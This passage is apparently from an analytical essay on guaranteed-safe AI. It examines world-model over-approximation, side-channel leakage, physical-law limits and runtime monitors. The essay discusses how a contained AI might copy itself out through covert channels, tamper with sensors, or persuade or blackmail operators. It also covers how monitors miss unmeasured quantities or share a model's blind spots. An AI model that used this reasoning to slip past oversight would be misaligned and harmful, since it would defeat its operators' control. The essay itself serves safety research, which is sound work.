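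The problem also occurs in realistic software. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program that uses a stack, a list from which the newest item is removed first. If each stack operation happens in a single step, an attacker who controls the order in which parts of the program run cannot force a public variable to match a secret. The paper then replaces the stack with a published design in which operations can overlap. The new stack refines the old one and preserves every safety property of the program, but the program no longer satisfies noninterference.

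Refinement does preserve some hyperproperties. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) calls a hyperproperty subset-closed if, whenever a set of traces satisfies it, every subset of those traces does too. Refinement preserves all such hyperproperties because it can only remove traces. The earlier definition of noninterference, which requires any two runs that differ only in their secrets to look the same to the attacker, is subset-closed, so if no pair of runs in the model reveals the secret, no pair in a machine that refines the model does either.

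| Requirement | What it asks of the set of runs | Survives refinement? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never enters the unsafe space | Each run is acceptable alone | Yes |
| Runs with the same public inputs have the same visible outputs | Every pair of runs matches | Yes |
| As above, and if one run hangs, so does the other | Every pair matches, including on whether it hangs | Yes |
| Any secret could accompany any observation | Certain further runs exist | No |

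The second requirement in the table is a hypersafety property, meaning that any violation can be detected from a finite part of a few runs. The third is not, because no finite observation can prove that a program will never resume. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) points out that the third is still subset-closed, so refinement preserves it.

Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow safety specifications to include hyperproperties, so guaranteed-safe AI has to deal with this problem. An engineer can handle it by choosing a subset-closed version of each requirement. The vague model in the example then fails, because some pairs of its runs have different outputs. To pass, it would need an extra assumption, for example that something unrelated to the secret determines the output. The engineer must then justify that assumption for the real machine.

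Requirements that something be possible raise a similar difficulty, because adding behaviour to the model can hide a danger. For example, if a specification requires that operators always have some way to switch an AI off, an over-approximate model might include a way that does not exist in reality, such as a shutdown signal that can always arrive in the model but never arrives in the real system.

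### Effects for which the model has no variable

Even a subset-closed requirement applies only to what the traces record. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) shows that a compiler preserves noninterference if the compiled program produces only traces of the original, but only for the inputs and outputs in those traces. If the traces do not record how long each step takes, the theorem does not rule out leaks to an attacker who can time the program.

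Enlarging the disturbance bound W covers omitted causes of the variables in the model, but it does not help with omitted effects that do harm without changing those variables. Suppose the tank's controller follows a secret recipe, and an outsider can hear when the heater switches on. The engineer could raise W to a thousand degrees, and the model would still contain only temperatures. The noise would count as a disturbance if it somehow warmed the tank, but it could also reveal the recipe without affecting the temperature. Similarly, the model accounts for a pump's vibration if it heats the contents, but not if it cracks a pipe.

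Measurements sometimes reveal that a model is missing a cause. In one version of the pendulum model, Lützow and colleagues allowed no disturbance in the equation that updates the angle. If the recorded angles and speeds contradict that equation, enlarging the other disturbances cannot make the model fit. The calculation then has no solution, which shows the engineer that something is wrong with the model. The calculation cannot reveal a missing effect that nobody recorded.

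Data processing can remove effects too. For an industrial robot, the same researchers smoothed the recorded angles, speeds and motor torques and kept ten readings a second. They note that their guarantees refer to the smoothed signals. A vibration too fast to appear in those signals could damage the robot without contradicting the model.

An engineer can add the missing variable and allow it to take any value. This is sound, but as with the password check, the duration could still depend on the secret. The engineer has to show that the duration does not depend on the secret, which is the aim of time protection.

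Hertzbleed shows what goes wrong when a model omits the relevant variable. A model that counted clock cycles had nothing to widen, because the count did not depend on the secret. Over-approximation would have helped only after somebody realised that the length of a cycle mattered.

### Sets of models in guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI applies over-approximation to probabilities as well as to physical quantities. A conventional probabilistic model takes a state and an action and returns one probability distribution over what happens next. The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues define can instead return a set of distributions to represent Knightian uncertainty.

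The difference affects which actions meet the specification. Suppose it limits the probability of serious harm to 1 per cent, and experts disagree about which of two models is right. A Bayesian analyst would give each model a weight, say 90 and 10 per cent, and use the weighted average of their estimates of that probability.

| Action | Harm in the first model | Harm in the second model | Weighted average | Worst case |
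|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 5% | 0.51% | 5% |
| B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The Bayesian would approve both actions and prefer A, while a verifier that requires safety in every model would reject A and approve B. The verifier's rule is more cautious and removes the need to defend the 90 per cent figure, which could be badly wrong if an adversary influenced which model was true.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, extends this approach from checking actions to choosing them. An agent keeps sets of distributions and chooses the policy whose worst-case expected result is best. The theory also describes how to update those sets as evidence arrives, so that the agent does not later abandon plans it had good reason to make. A hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent whose surroundings are too complicated to describe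 completely. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work among several mathematical treatments of nondeterminism, without committing to one.

They consider sets especially useful for modelling people. A model that accurately predicted human behaviour would be extremely complex, and they expect it would itself amount to a general AI and be hard to inspect. They suggest that the world model instead specify a set of ways each person might behave, and that the verifier check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Such a model can be simple enough to read because it does not have to predict which behaviour will occur.

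People can also be very confident in a loose description while knowing few details. In an online discussion of the proposal, a defender gave the example of a building chosen at random from anywhere on Earth. Any particular floor plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. If a safety proof relies only on the building having a door and a roof, uncertainty about the floor plan does not matter.

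But a set of models protects against error only if it contains an adequate description of reality. Adding more distributions over the same states and observations, like increasing W, cannot introduce a variable that all the models lack. The top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale is a specification that holds in every possible world, which would need no world model. They think engineers might achieve this for sensors, but not for social phenomena.

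### When caution forbids every useful action

A critic in the same discussion doubted that conservatism would make world models much easier to build. The critic's main example was an AI that writes software. Some programs exploit zero-days, flaws that the people responsible for fixing them do not yet know about. If the world model cannot distinguish such a program from a harmless one, the verifier has to reject both.

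Suppose the model predicts the same set of outcomes for programs *p* and *q*, and *q* would cause harm in reality. Because a sound over-approximation includes every outcome that could really occur, that harm is among the predicted outcomes of *q*, and therefore of *p*. A verifier that requires every outcome to be safe then rejects *p*, even if *p* only sorts a list of names. The critic thought that telling the two programs apart would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. The critic also doubted that anyone could prove much about a model that needed too much computation to run on many inputs.

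The set-based treatment of people has the same problem. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading a message, then any message might lead to a crime, and the verifier has to forbid them all. To permit useful messages, the model has to limit how people might respond, and somebody has to justify those limits, just as the tank's engineer has to justify W.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a general reply to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside an opaque AI, in a form that nobody could audit or use in a proof.

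The best reply is to restrict what the world model must predict. The defender in the discussion argued that it only has to predict the variables in the specification, for the outputs the AI can produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without predicting what its users will do. The critic answered that safety-relevant variables can depend on almost anything that happens between the AI's outputs and those variables, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world in general.

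Which of them is right depends on how the AI's output can affect those variables. An earthquake acts on a bridge through forces at its foundations, which engineers can bound, but a persuasive message can influence a reader's later behaviour in many ways, few of which anyone knows how to bound.

The restriction works well for translating software from one programming language to another, an example Dalrymple and colleagues use. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain classes of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The verifier does not have to recognise every possible exploit, because it can compare the new program with the old one. However, any flaw in the old program's intended behaviour would carry over, and so would any omission from the description of the attacker.

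The critic accepted that people can check code in such ways, but asked what a new world model would add to existing tools. The defender suggested drug development. A detailed model of the human body might let a verifier prove that a chemical is safe to swallow, even if the AI that designed it knows many things the model leaves out. The proposal is plausible and would be a real advance, but no such model exists yet. A rough one would have to reject most new drugs, since small changes to a molecule can make it toxic.

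The defender also used chess to argue that the model can be much simpler than the AI it checks. Learning the rules of chess is far easier than learning to play well. A verifier with an accurate model of the rules could prove that an AI cannot lose within a certain number of moves, while human testers might overlook the strategy that beats it. If people trained a neural network to learn the rules, they could estimate its error rate statistically. Conformance researchers have begun to adapt their methods to neural networks by placing uncertainty sets around their predictions. The defender conceded that the chess AI might steer towards positions where the model was wrong, which an average error rate does not rule out.

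For more ambitious systems, the defender proposed narrow guarantees that an AI never tampers with a particular sensor, communicates outside a trusted channel or copies itself to another computer. Over-approximation suits the sensor guarantee best, because designers can choose a casing that withstands more force and heat than the AI's equipment can apply, without knowing how the AI would try to damage the sensor.

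The guarantee about communication is harder because its model needs a variable for every physical quantity that could carry a message, including any that nobody has yet thought of using. An AI would also have to communicate to copy itself, but a loose bound on the rate of communication may be enough to prevent copying. If all the unintended channels together carried at most one bit a second, an AI that occupied a terabyte would need about 250,000 years to copy itself through them. It could still send a short password in under two minutes. Someone would also have to show that the channels stay within that limit.

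## What limits from physical law can and cannot rule out

An over-approximation needs a limit on how strongly the levels below the model can disturb it, and measurements are weak evidence for that limit when an attacker chooses the conditions. Physical law looks like a better source. Conservation of energy and the speed of light constrain every level of description, so if known physics is right about ordinary machines, a limit derived from these laws needs no model of the lower levels.

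Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring shows why limits from physical law are appealing. The weight's energy limits how far it can travel. With 2 joules of energy and a spring stiffness of 400 newtons per metre, it cannot move more than 0.1 metres from its resting position, however much time passes. Friction is complicated to model accurately, but the limit holds without such a model because friction only turns motion into heat.

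Extra energy could come from heat as well as from an attacker's push. A one-kilogram steel spring at room temperature contains tens of thousands of joules of heat, and conservation of energy alone would allow that heat to fling the weight across the room. The second law of thermodynamics makes this overwhelmingly unlikely, because the random movements of atoms almost never combine into one large push.

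### How far away a reply can come from

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips want to know where the chips end up, and the speed of light offers a way to check. A trusted server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number and times the chip's signed reply. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the signals have covered at most *ct* out and back, where *c* is the speed of light, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

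d ≤ ct/2.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a verifier sends a number and receives a reply to it within 1 millisecond, the reply cannot have come from anything more than 150 kilometres away. The number has to be unpredictable because a distant accomplice could otherwise prepare the reply in advance.

A dishonest owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that long delays would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. Satellite positioning is much easier to fake, and doing so can cost as little as about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

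The figure of 150 kilometres uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, so an inspector who assumed the reply came through fibre would place the chip within 100 kilometres. An owner with a radio link could make that conclusion false. Inspectors could also allow for ordinary network congestion, but IAPS warns that an owner with a private fibre line could avoid it. Each refinement makes the estimate more precise by adding an assumption about the owner's equipment. In practice, IAPS expects delay-based methods to locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

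The distance limit applies to the device that sent the reply, which may not be the chip. A chip proves its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. A smuggler could then leave the key in a small computer near the landmark and ship the chip anywhere. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware, a method that re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Inspectors who relied on it would need evidence that nobody can imitate a fingerprint.

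The speed of light is much less useful for containing an AI that already has a network connection. Light can travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth, in about 67 milliseconds, so if an AI runs for even a tenth of a second, this limit does not rule out any target on Earth.

### Stored energy and small triggers

Suppose a sealed robot carries a battery that holds one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, enough to bring about 11 litres of water from room temperature to the boil. If it has no other energy source, its movements, heat and radio signals together cannot use more than that, however well it plans. An engineer who knows how much energy it takes to break a container can compare that amount with the battery's capacity without predicting what the robot will try.

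Conservation of energy does not determine how much energy the robot starts with. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of any material contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, more than a 20-megaton bomb releases, so a limit based on the conservation law alone would be too high to be useful. The figure of 3.6 million joules is right only if the robot cannot release nuclear energy or burn its own parts. The nuclear assumption is safe for ordinary materials, but the assumption about burning may not be, because a lithium battery that catches fire can release more heat than the electrical energy it stores.

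Energy limits work best against actions that need a great deal of energy. Omohundro has suggested calculating the time and energy an AI would need to leave the range where accepted physics applies, for example by creating a black hole. The limits are less reassuring for ordinary hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary with enough energy could probably destroy any device. They want the wider system to survive the loss, and each device to erase its cryptographic keys when its sensors detect tampering, so that the attacker gains nothing usable. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the erasure on purpose to disable the system.

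Much serious harm uses energy that someone else has already stored. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that protected US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years. Typing eight digits takes a small fraction of a joule, while a one-megaton warhead releases about 4 × 10¹⁵ joules. That energy was already in the warhead, so the launch would not violate conservation of energy, and limiting the typist's energy would not prevent it.

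Dams, fuel depots and power grids also hold energy that a small signal can release. To use an energy limit against this kind of harm, an engineer has to count every energy store the device could trigger. That requires a model of the device's surroundings, which the conservation law seemed to make unnecessary.

### How much information a leak can carry

Triggers need little energy because they work by carrying information. Physics limits that too, at least for some kinds of signal. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed that a radio link or similar channel can carry at most

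C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

bits a second. Here *W* is the bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies in use, *P* is the signal power that reaches the receiver, and *N* is the power of the noise. Heat alone produces noise of N = kTW, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Because log₂(1 + x) is never greater than x/ln 2, the channel satisfies

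C ≤ P/(kT ln 2)

at any bandwidth.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leak that delivers one microwatt to a receiver could therefore carry up to 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte AI could copy itself out in about 0.02 seconds. The limit of one bit a second discussed earlier would make copying impractical, but to guarantee it with this formula, an engineer would have to show that the receiver gets less than about 3 × 10⁻²¹ watts.

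Ordinary computers can far exceed that limit. *A Practical Methodology for Measuring the Side-Channel Signal Available to the Attacker* (Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic, 2014) describes an experiment in which a laptop switched between two kinds of instruction about 80,000 times a second while an antenna 10 centimetres away recorded the resulting signal. The signal energy per instruction ranged from about 0.6 × 10⁻²¹ to 12 × 10⁻²¹ joules, depending on which two instructions were paired. The lowest readings were mostly measurement error, since the researchers got similar ones when both instructions were the same. If a program chose between the two most easily distinguished instructions a million times a second, the antenna would receive about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts, four million times the engineer's limit.

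Callan and colleagues thought an attacker probably could not identify an instruction from a single occurrence, but programs often use the same key many times, which lets an attacker combine many weak signals. The noise in their instrument was also about 1,400 times the thermal minimum, so a better receiver might pick up more.

Shannon's formula gives an upper limit on the leak, and the true leak may be far smaller. A one-microwatt radio signal, for example, reveals nothing about a secret if it does not depend on that secret. To rely on this independence, an engineer would have to prove noninterference for a model that includes the signal.

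The ceiling also depends on the attacker's equipment. *T* is the temperature of the noise in the receiver, and an attacker who cooled the receiver to 3 kelvin and shielded it from warmer surroundings could get 100 times as many bits from the same power. The formula also assumes that noise adds to the signal, as it does in a radio link. Other ways of communicating have no minimum energy per bit. For example, someone can carry a memory card out of the building, and in principle move it slowly enough to lose almost no energy to friction.

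Even a reliable limit on the number of bits would not limit what those bits can do. An eight-digit launch code contains about 27 bits, so at one bit a second it would leak in less than half a minute. In an online discussion with Omohundro, one participant described a program that sends a database server a series of requests that are harmless individually but together trigger an unknown bug. The energy, speed and length of those requests do not distinguish them from safe ones.

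Physical law strongly limits how far and how fast a device can act and how much of its own energy it can deliver, but only weakly limits what the device can communicate and what happens as a result.

### Shielding, noise and distance

Engineers can still use a Faraday cage, an enclosure made of conducting metal, to weaken the radio waves that reach an attacker. To reduce a one-microwatt signal to the limit for one bit a second, the cage would have to weaken it by a factor of 3.5 × 10¹⁴. Weakening it by a factor of 10¹⁰ would still leave enough power for up to 35,000 bits a second.

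Deriving the performance of a real Faraday cage from Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, requires a description of its seams, doors and cable holes. Engineers instead measure the performance at particular frequencies. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through thin metal more easily than radio waves do, and researchers have used a processor's magnetic field to send data to a nearby phone. Engineers who tested only radio frequencies would miss such a channel.

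Deliberate noise makes the signal harder to pick out. If a generator raises the noise to a million times the thermal level across the whole band, the maximum data rate of a one-microwatt signal falls from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 3.5 × 10⁸ bits a second. This calculation assumes that the attacker cannot separate the noise from the signal. An attacker who could predict the generator's output, or put a second antenna beside the generator, could subtract much of the noise.

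Distance lowers the ceiling on the data rate because radio waves spread out. If a source radiates power *P* equally in all directions, an antenna of area *A* at distance *r* collects PA/(4πr²). With a one-microwatt source, a one-square-metre antenna and room-temperature noise, the ceiling does not fall to one bit a second until about 5,300 kilometres. An antenna with 100 times the area would increase that distance tenfold. The formula assumes open space, but a power cable might carry the signal much farther.

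Bernstein (2018), in *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?*, argues that the cost of stealing a secret from physical signals seems to grow only as a fixed power of the distance. He recommends choosing defences by how much they raise the attacker's costs. His suggestions include shielding, added noise, masking and chips that use less energy, but he calls their benefits guesses until somebody measures them. Callan and colleagues found that hardware defences can greatly reduce leakage without eliminating it. An attacker then needs better equipment, a closer position or more time.

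Slowing an attack can be enough if the secret is short-lived. At a thousandth of a bit a second, a 256-bit key would take about three days to leak, so an operator who replaced the key every day would do so before all of it had leaked. The operator still needs evidence for the leakage rate, and this defence does not help with a secret that never changes.

### Harm that the laws of physics make impossible

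In a December 2023 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark said he wanted harm by a superintelligent adversary to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", because he argued that just trying to prevent it is not enough. His examples were an adversary hacking the nuclear codes to start a war and one creating a designer pandemic.

Cryptographers have long argued over a similar claim about quantum key distribution, in which two people agree on a secret key by exchanging particles of light. Measuring such a particle generally disturbs it, so an eavesdropper causes errors that the two people can detect. Ordinary encryption usually depends on certain calculations being too hard for an attacker. Portmann and Renner (2021) write in *Security in quantum cryptography* that the security of quantum cryptography instead "relies entirely on the laws of quantum mechanics".

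Bernstein had already objected that a theorem supporting such a claim should start from the laws of physics and a description of what the two people physically do. The published proofs never use Maxwell's equations, although electronics control the equipment. They assume that the eavesdropper cannot observe the secret steps inside the equipment. Bernstein described an attacker who records radio signals with a large array of receivers and works out the keys later. Storing a gigabyte per second would cost around a million dollars a year. He said he had no experimental evidence that this attack works, but he saw no justification for claiming that it must fail.

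He also argued that no shielding can hide a secret completely. He cited the holographic principle, a proposal from quantum gravity research that a distant surface encodes everything happening inside it. This argument is much more speculative than his main objection, which relies only on ordinary radio waves.

Scarani and Kurtsiefer (2009) give a simpler example in *The black paper of quantum cryptography*. The laws of physics do not prevent someone from reading a detector's results, and anyone who can read them can break the system. Quantum mechanics protects the light traveling between two buildings, even against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, but not the equipment inside the buildings.

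Tegmark's claim has a similar weakness, and so does the comparison of safe hardware to physical law in his paper with Omohundro. Physical law rules out perpetual motion for every arrangement of matter, but a chip that blocks forbidden code is one particular arrangement, and an adversary may be able to change it. Rowhammer attacks change bits in memory without breaking any physical law, and a thief could replace the chip.

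Engineers might be able to prove a more careful version of the claim, that a particular chip cannot run forbidden code if it starts in a known state and faces only limited interference. The laws of physics would supply only some of the premises. The engineers would also need evidence about how the factory made the chip and what the adversary can do to it.

No physical law forbids a nuclear launch, because engineers designed the missiles to launch on receiving the right signal. They could instead make a launch require something a signal cannot provide, such as a metal part of the firing circuit that officers keep in a distant safe. The officers would then be the weak point, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AI systems could persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

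A designer pandemic is harder to rule out by physical means. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, which fit into less than 8 kilobytes, and a DNA synthesiser uses the same chemicals and about the same energy to make a harmless sequence of that length. Tegmark and Omohundro propose synthesisers that run only with a proof of safety, but such a proof depends on biology as well as physics. Conservation of matter gives a cruder limit, because a synthesiser with enough chemicals for only 50 letters cannot make a whole genome, whatever instructions it receives, unless somebody refills it.

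## Accepting stated assumptions and a measured residual risk

A proof about a chip takes some of its premises from physical law and the rest from evidence about factories, operators and attackers. Such evidence always leaves some doubt, but engineers in other fields accept doubt if it is small. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. On this view, the regress of levels can stop once the remaining risk is low enough, provided this risk includes the chance that the model is wrong.

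Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could define "low enough" risk by limiting how often accidents of each size may happen in a year. The safety specification would contain these limits, which they think the public should ideally help choose.

### Grades of model and grades of proof

Dalrymple's group does not expect every project to reach the same standard. Verified abstractions of physics are only one of the six levels on their scale of world models.

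| Level | World model | What its users mainly have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | The AI's training |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The simulator's predictions |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test by checking whether they give enough weight to models from the scientific literature | The learning method and the tests |
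| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' judgement |
| 4 | Formally verified abstractions of physics | Known physics and the starting conditions |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | The specification and the proof |

A second scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels consist of tests, including automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At level 6, the search would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 8, users also know how much it has left uncovered after a limited time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

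A high grade on one scale cannot make up for a low grade on the other. A level 9 verifier might prove that the probability of failure is zero relative to a level 1 simulator, but the real probability would still depend on the simulator's errors.

Critics thought advocates of guaranteed-safe AI were promising a failure rate of zero. A participant in the 2024 online discussion replied to one critic that the framework requires a quantified bound on the probability of harm. The critic answered that a loose bound would be of little interest, because even a 1 per cent chance that a DNA synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen is far too high. The critic also suspected that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need nearly as much modelling as one with almost 100 per cent confidence.

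The critic is right about 1 per cent, especially if attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts give an attacker a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. But a bound can be far below 1 per cent without being zero. At one in a billion per attempt, an attacker who tried a million times would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. Justifying such a small number for the real machine is harder, and the critic's point about modelling is stronger here.

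### Why a stronger proof may barely reduce the risk

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied what happens when an argument for a tiny risk may itself be flawed. One of their examples was the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Applied to a world model, their formula is

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong).

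The vertical bar means "given that". A verifier can bound only the first of these four probabilities. Suppose it proves a bound of 10⁻⁹, the model has a 10⁻³ chance of being wrong, and a wrong model leads to harm with probability 10⁻². The first product is then at most 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁵, so almost all the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

| Case | Proved bound | P(model wrong) | P(harm given model wrong) | Total risk |
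|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Proof 1,000 times stronger | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Model wrong a tenth as often | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Adversary exploits any error | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 1 | About 10⁻³ |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the total by about 0.01 per cent. The proof is still valuable, because without it the first product might be far larger than 10⁻⁵. But once the proved bound is well below the risk from model error, further effort is better spent on the model.

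In the starting case, a flaw in the model leads to harm 1 per cent of the time under ordinary circumstances. An adversary who can create the circumstances in which the flaw causes harm may raise this probability close to 100 per cent. The chance that the model is wrong may also rise, because an omission that would never matter by accident becomes an error once somebody can exploit it.

The total can also mislead when many machines rely on the same model. Over a million uses, a risk of 10⁻⁵ per use gives an average of ten accidents. But there will almost certainly be none unless the model is wrong, in which case there will be about 10,000. A regulator who looked only at the average would overlook this small chance of disaster.

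### Estimating the chance of a wrong model

An estimate of P(model wrong) has to come from outside the proof. One approach is to ask how often similar arguments have been wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide. That rate could be too high for safety models, which may be better than the average paper, or too low, because journals retract only some of the papers that contain errors.

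An estimate of the residual risk has to include the chance that the model leaves out something important, as past failures show. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because one form of lithium in the fuel that they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. Checking their arithmetic more carefully would not have revealed the mistake. The attacks on computers described earlier involved similar omissions, but they are too biased a sample to show how often such omissions occur.

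Experience with the machine itself can lower the estimate. Suppose again that a wrong model leads to harm in 1 per cent of ordinary uses. If the model were wrong, the chance of 460 harmless uses in a row would be about 1 in 100, so a clean record of that length would reduce P(model wrong) from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. This reasoning fails if an adversary knows about the flaw and waits for a more valuable occasion to exploit it, because the record would look the same and the operators would become more confident without good reason.

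Separate teams could also model the same machine and compare their predictions. Where the predictions differ, at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the teams may have learned from the same textbooks and left out the same effect. Most cryptographers' models before 1996, for example, omitted running time.

Omohundro has said he would like precise, provable estimates of how likely an assumption such as molecular chaos is to be false, but he doubts the philosophical groundwork for them exists. In the meantime, experts may be able to give only a range. If they put P(model wrong) between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and the chance of harm from a wrong model stays at 1 per cent, the total risk is between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. A cautious regulator would use the higher figure, the same rule that guaranteed-safe AI applies to Knightian uncertainty inside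 the world model.

### Monitors that check the model while the machine runs

Operators can supplement the estimate they made before switching the machine on with checks while it runs. A runtime monitor compares what the machine does with what the model allows, and raises an alarm if the behaviour falls outside those limits. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed a method called ModelPlex that derives such monitors from a verified model by proof. As long as the measured behaviour passes the monitor's checks, the safety proof applies to that run of the real machine.

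The tank controller from earlier shows how this works. Its model was x′ = 0.9x + w, and the safety limit of 2 degrees relied on |w| never exceeding 0.2. From each pair of temperature readings, a monitor can calculate

w = x′ − 0.9x

and raise an alarm if the result is outside the bound. If an attacker holds *w* at 0.3, the first minute's readings reveal it. The temperature does not pass the limit until the eleventh minute, so the operators have about ten minutes to act.

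If each sensor reading can be wrong by 0.05 degrees, the calculated *w* can be wrong by up to 0.095. To catch every true value beyond 0.2, the monitor has to raise the alarm at 0.105, so harmless disturbances of 0.1 will sometimes set it off. The warning also comes too late if a disturbance can heat the tank by 5 degrees in a minute. The engineer therefore still needs a bound on how quickly a disturbance can change the temperature, although this bound can be much looser than the one in the original proof.

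An alarm helps only if the machine can then reach a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller mid-journey, so they recommend a trustworthy backup. A car's backup would have a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about the road, so that it keeps working after the main model has failed. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Omohundro calls for infrastructure that detects attempts to leave the range of tested physics, which would extend monitoring to the physical laws themselves.

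A monitor can share the error it is supposed to catch. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a monitor that simulates a car's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. If the monitor uses the car's neural networks' model of the road, and that model omits a pedestrian, the monitor will approve driving through where the pedestrian is standing.

They therefore favour a guard with its own simple model, such as automatic emergency braking that uses radar and the car's basic dynamics. Engineers can give strong assurance for such a system in a narrow setting, for example forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But the system may brake for a cardboard box, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

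Monitors are weakest on quantities that nobody thought to measure, and these are also the quantities that best support the regress argument. A monitor that reads only the tank's temperature cannot detect that the sound of the heater is revealing a secret recipe. A monitor that counts clock cycles would have missed Hertzbleed. Some attacks do not change the machine's behaviour at all. Someone who records a computer's radio emissions from the next room may leave no trace inside it, so even a perfect record of its internal state would show nothing unusual.

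Secrecy is also hard to monitor, because noninterference is a property of pairs of runs and a monitor usually observes only one. It can check that a password comparison took three microseconds, but not whether the comparison would have taken one microsecond with a different secret. An attacker who can reach the sensors or the monitor's memory might also falsify the readings.

### ACAS X and the assumptions behind its proof

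Monitors work best when engineers have written down what the monitors should check. Safety engineers do this in an assurance case, which states the claims about a system and gives the arguments and evidence for each. Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. In their stricter tradition, nobody can make such a case directly for a large neural network, so assurance has to come from guards around it.

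A formal proof can support one branch of an assurance case. ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, gives pilots advice such as "climb" when another aircraft comes too close. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X*, proved in which situations such advice is safe. They defined dangerously close as within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

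A simplified calculation shows what the proof has to establish. Suppose another aircraft is approaching in level flight at the same height, and ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the aircraft accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, it takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet. The remaining 61 feet of the required 100 take another 2.4 seconds. If the pilot needs 5 seconds to react, the manoeuvre takes about 10.5 seconds, so the advice is safe if the aircraft will not come within 500 feet of each other horizontally for at least that long.

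The researchers compared their safe situations with the advice that versions of ACAS X gave and found conflicts, many of which they examined further in simulations. The proof covered only part of the problem, but it was still useful because it showed the developers which situations to examine.

Its conclusion depends on assumptions that somebody has to support with other evidence:

| Assumption | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
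|---|---|---|
| The pilot follows the advice in time | Simulator trials and flight records | A controller gives the opposite instruction |
| The aircraft can climb as the model predicts | Performance tests and maintenance records | An engine fails |
| The other aircraft keeps to its course | Radar records | It climbs too, and the gap never opens |
| Reported positions are accurate | Tests of sensors and radios | Someone broadcasts false signals |

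The first assumption, that pilots follow the system's advice, has failed before. In 2002 two aircraft carrying the earlier system, TCAS, collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and hit a cargo plane whose crew was descending on the advice of their own TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A proof that relied on this assumption could have been valid and still not have prevented the collision.

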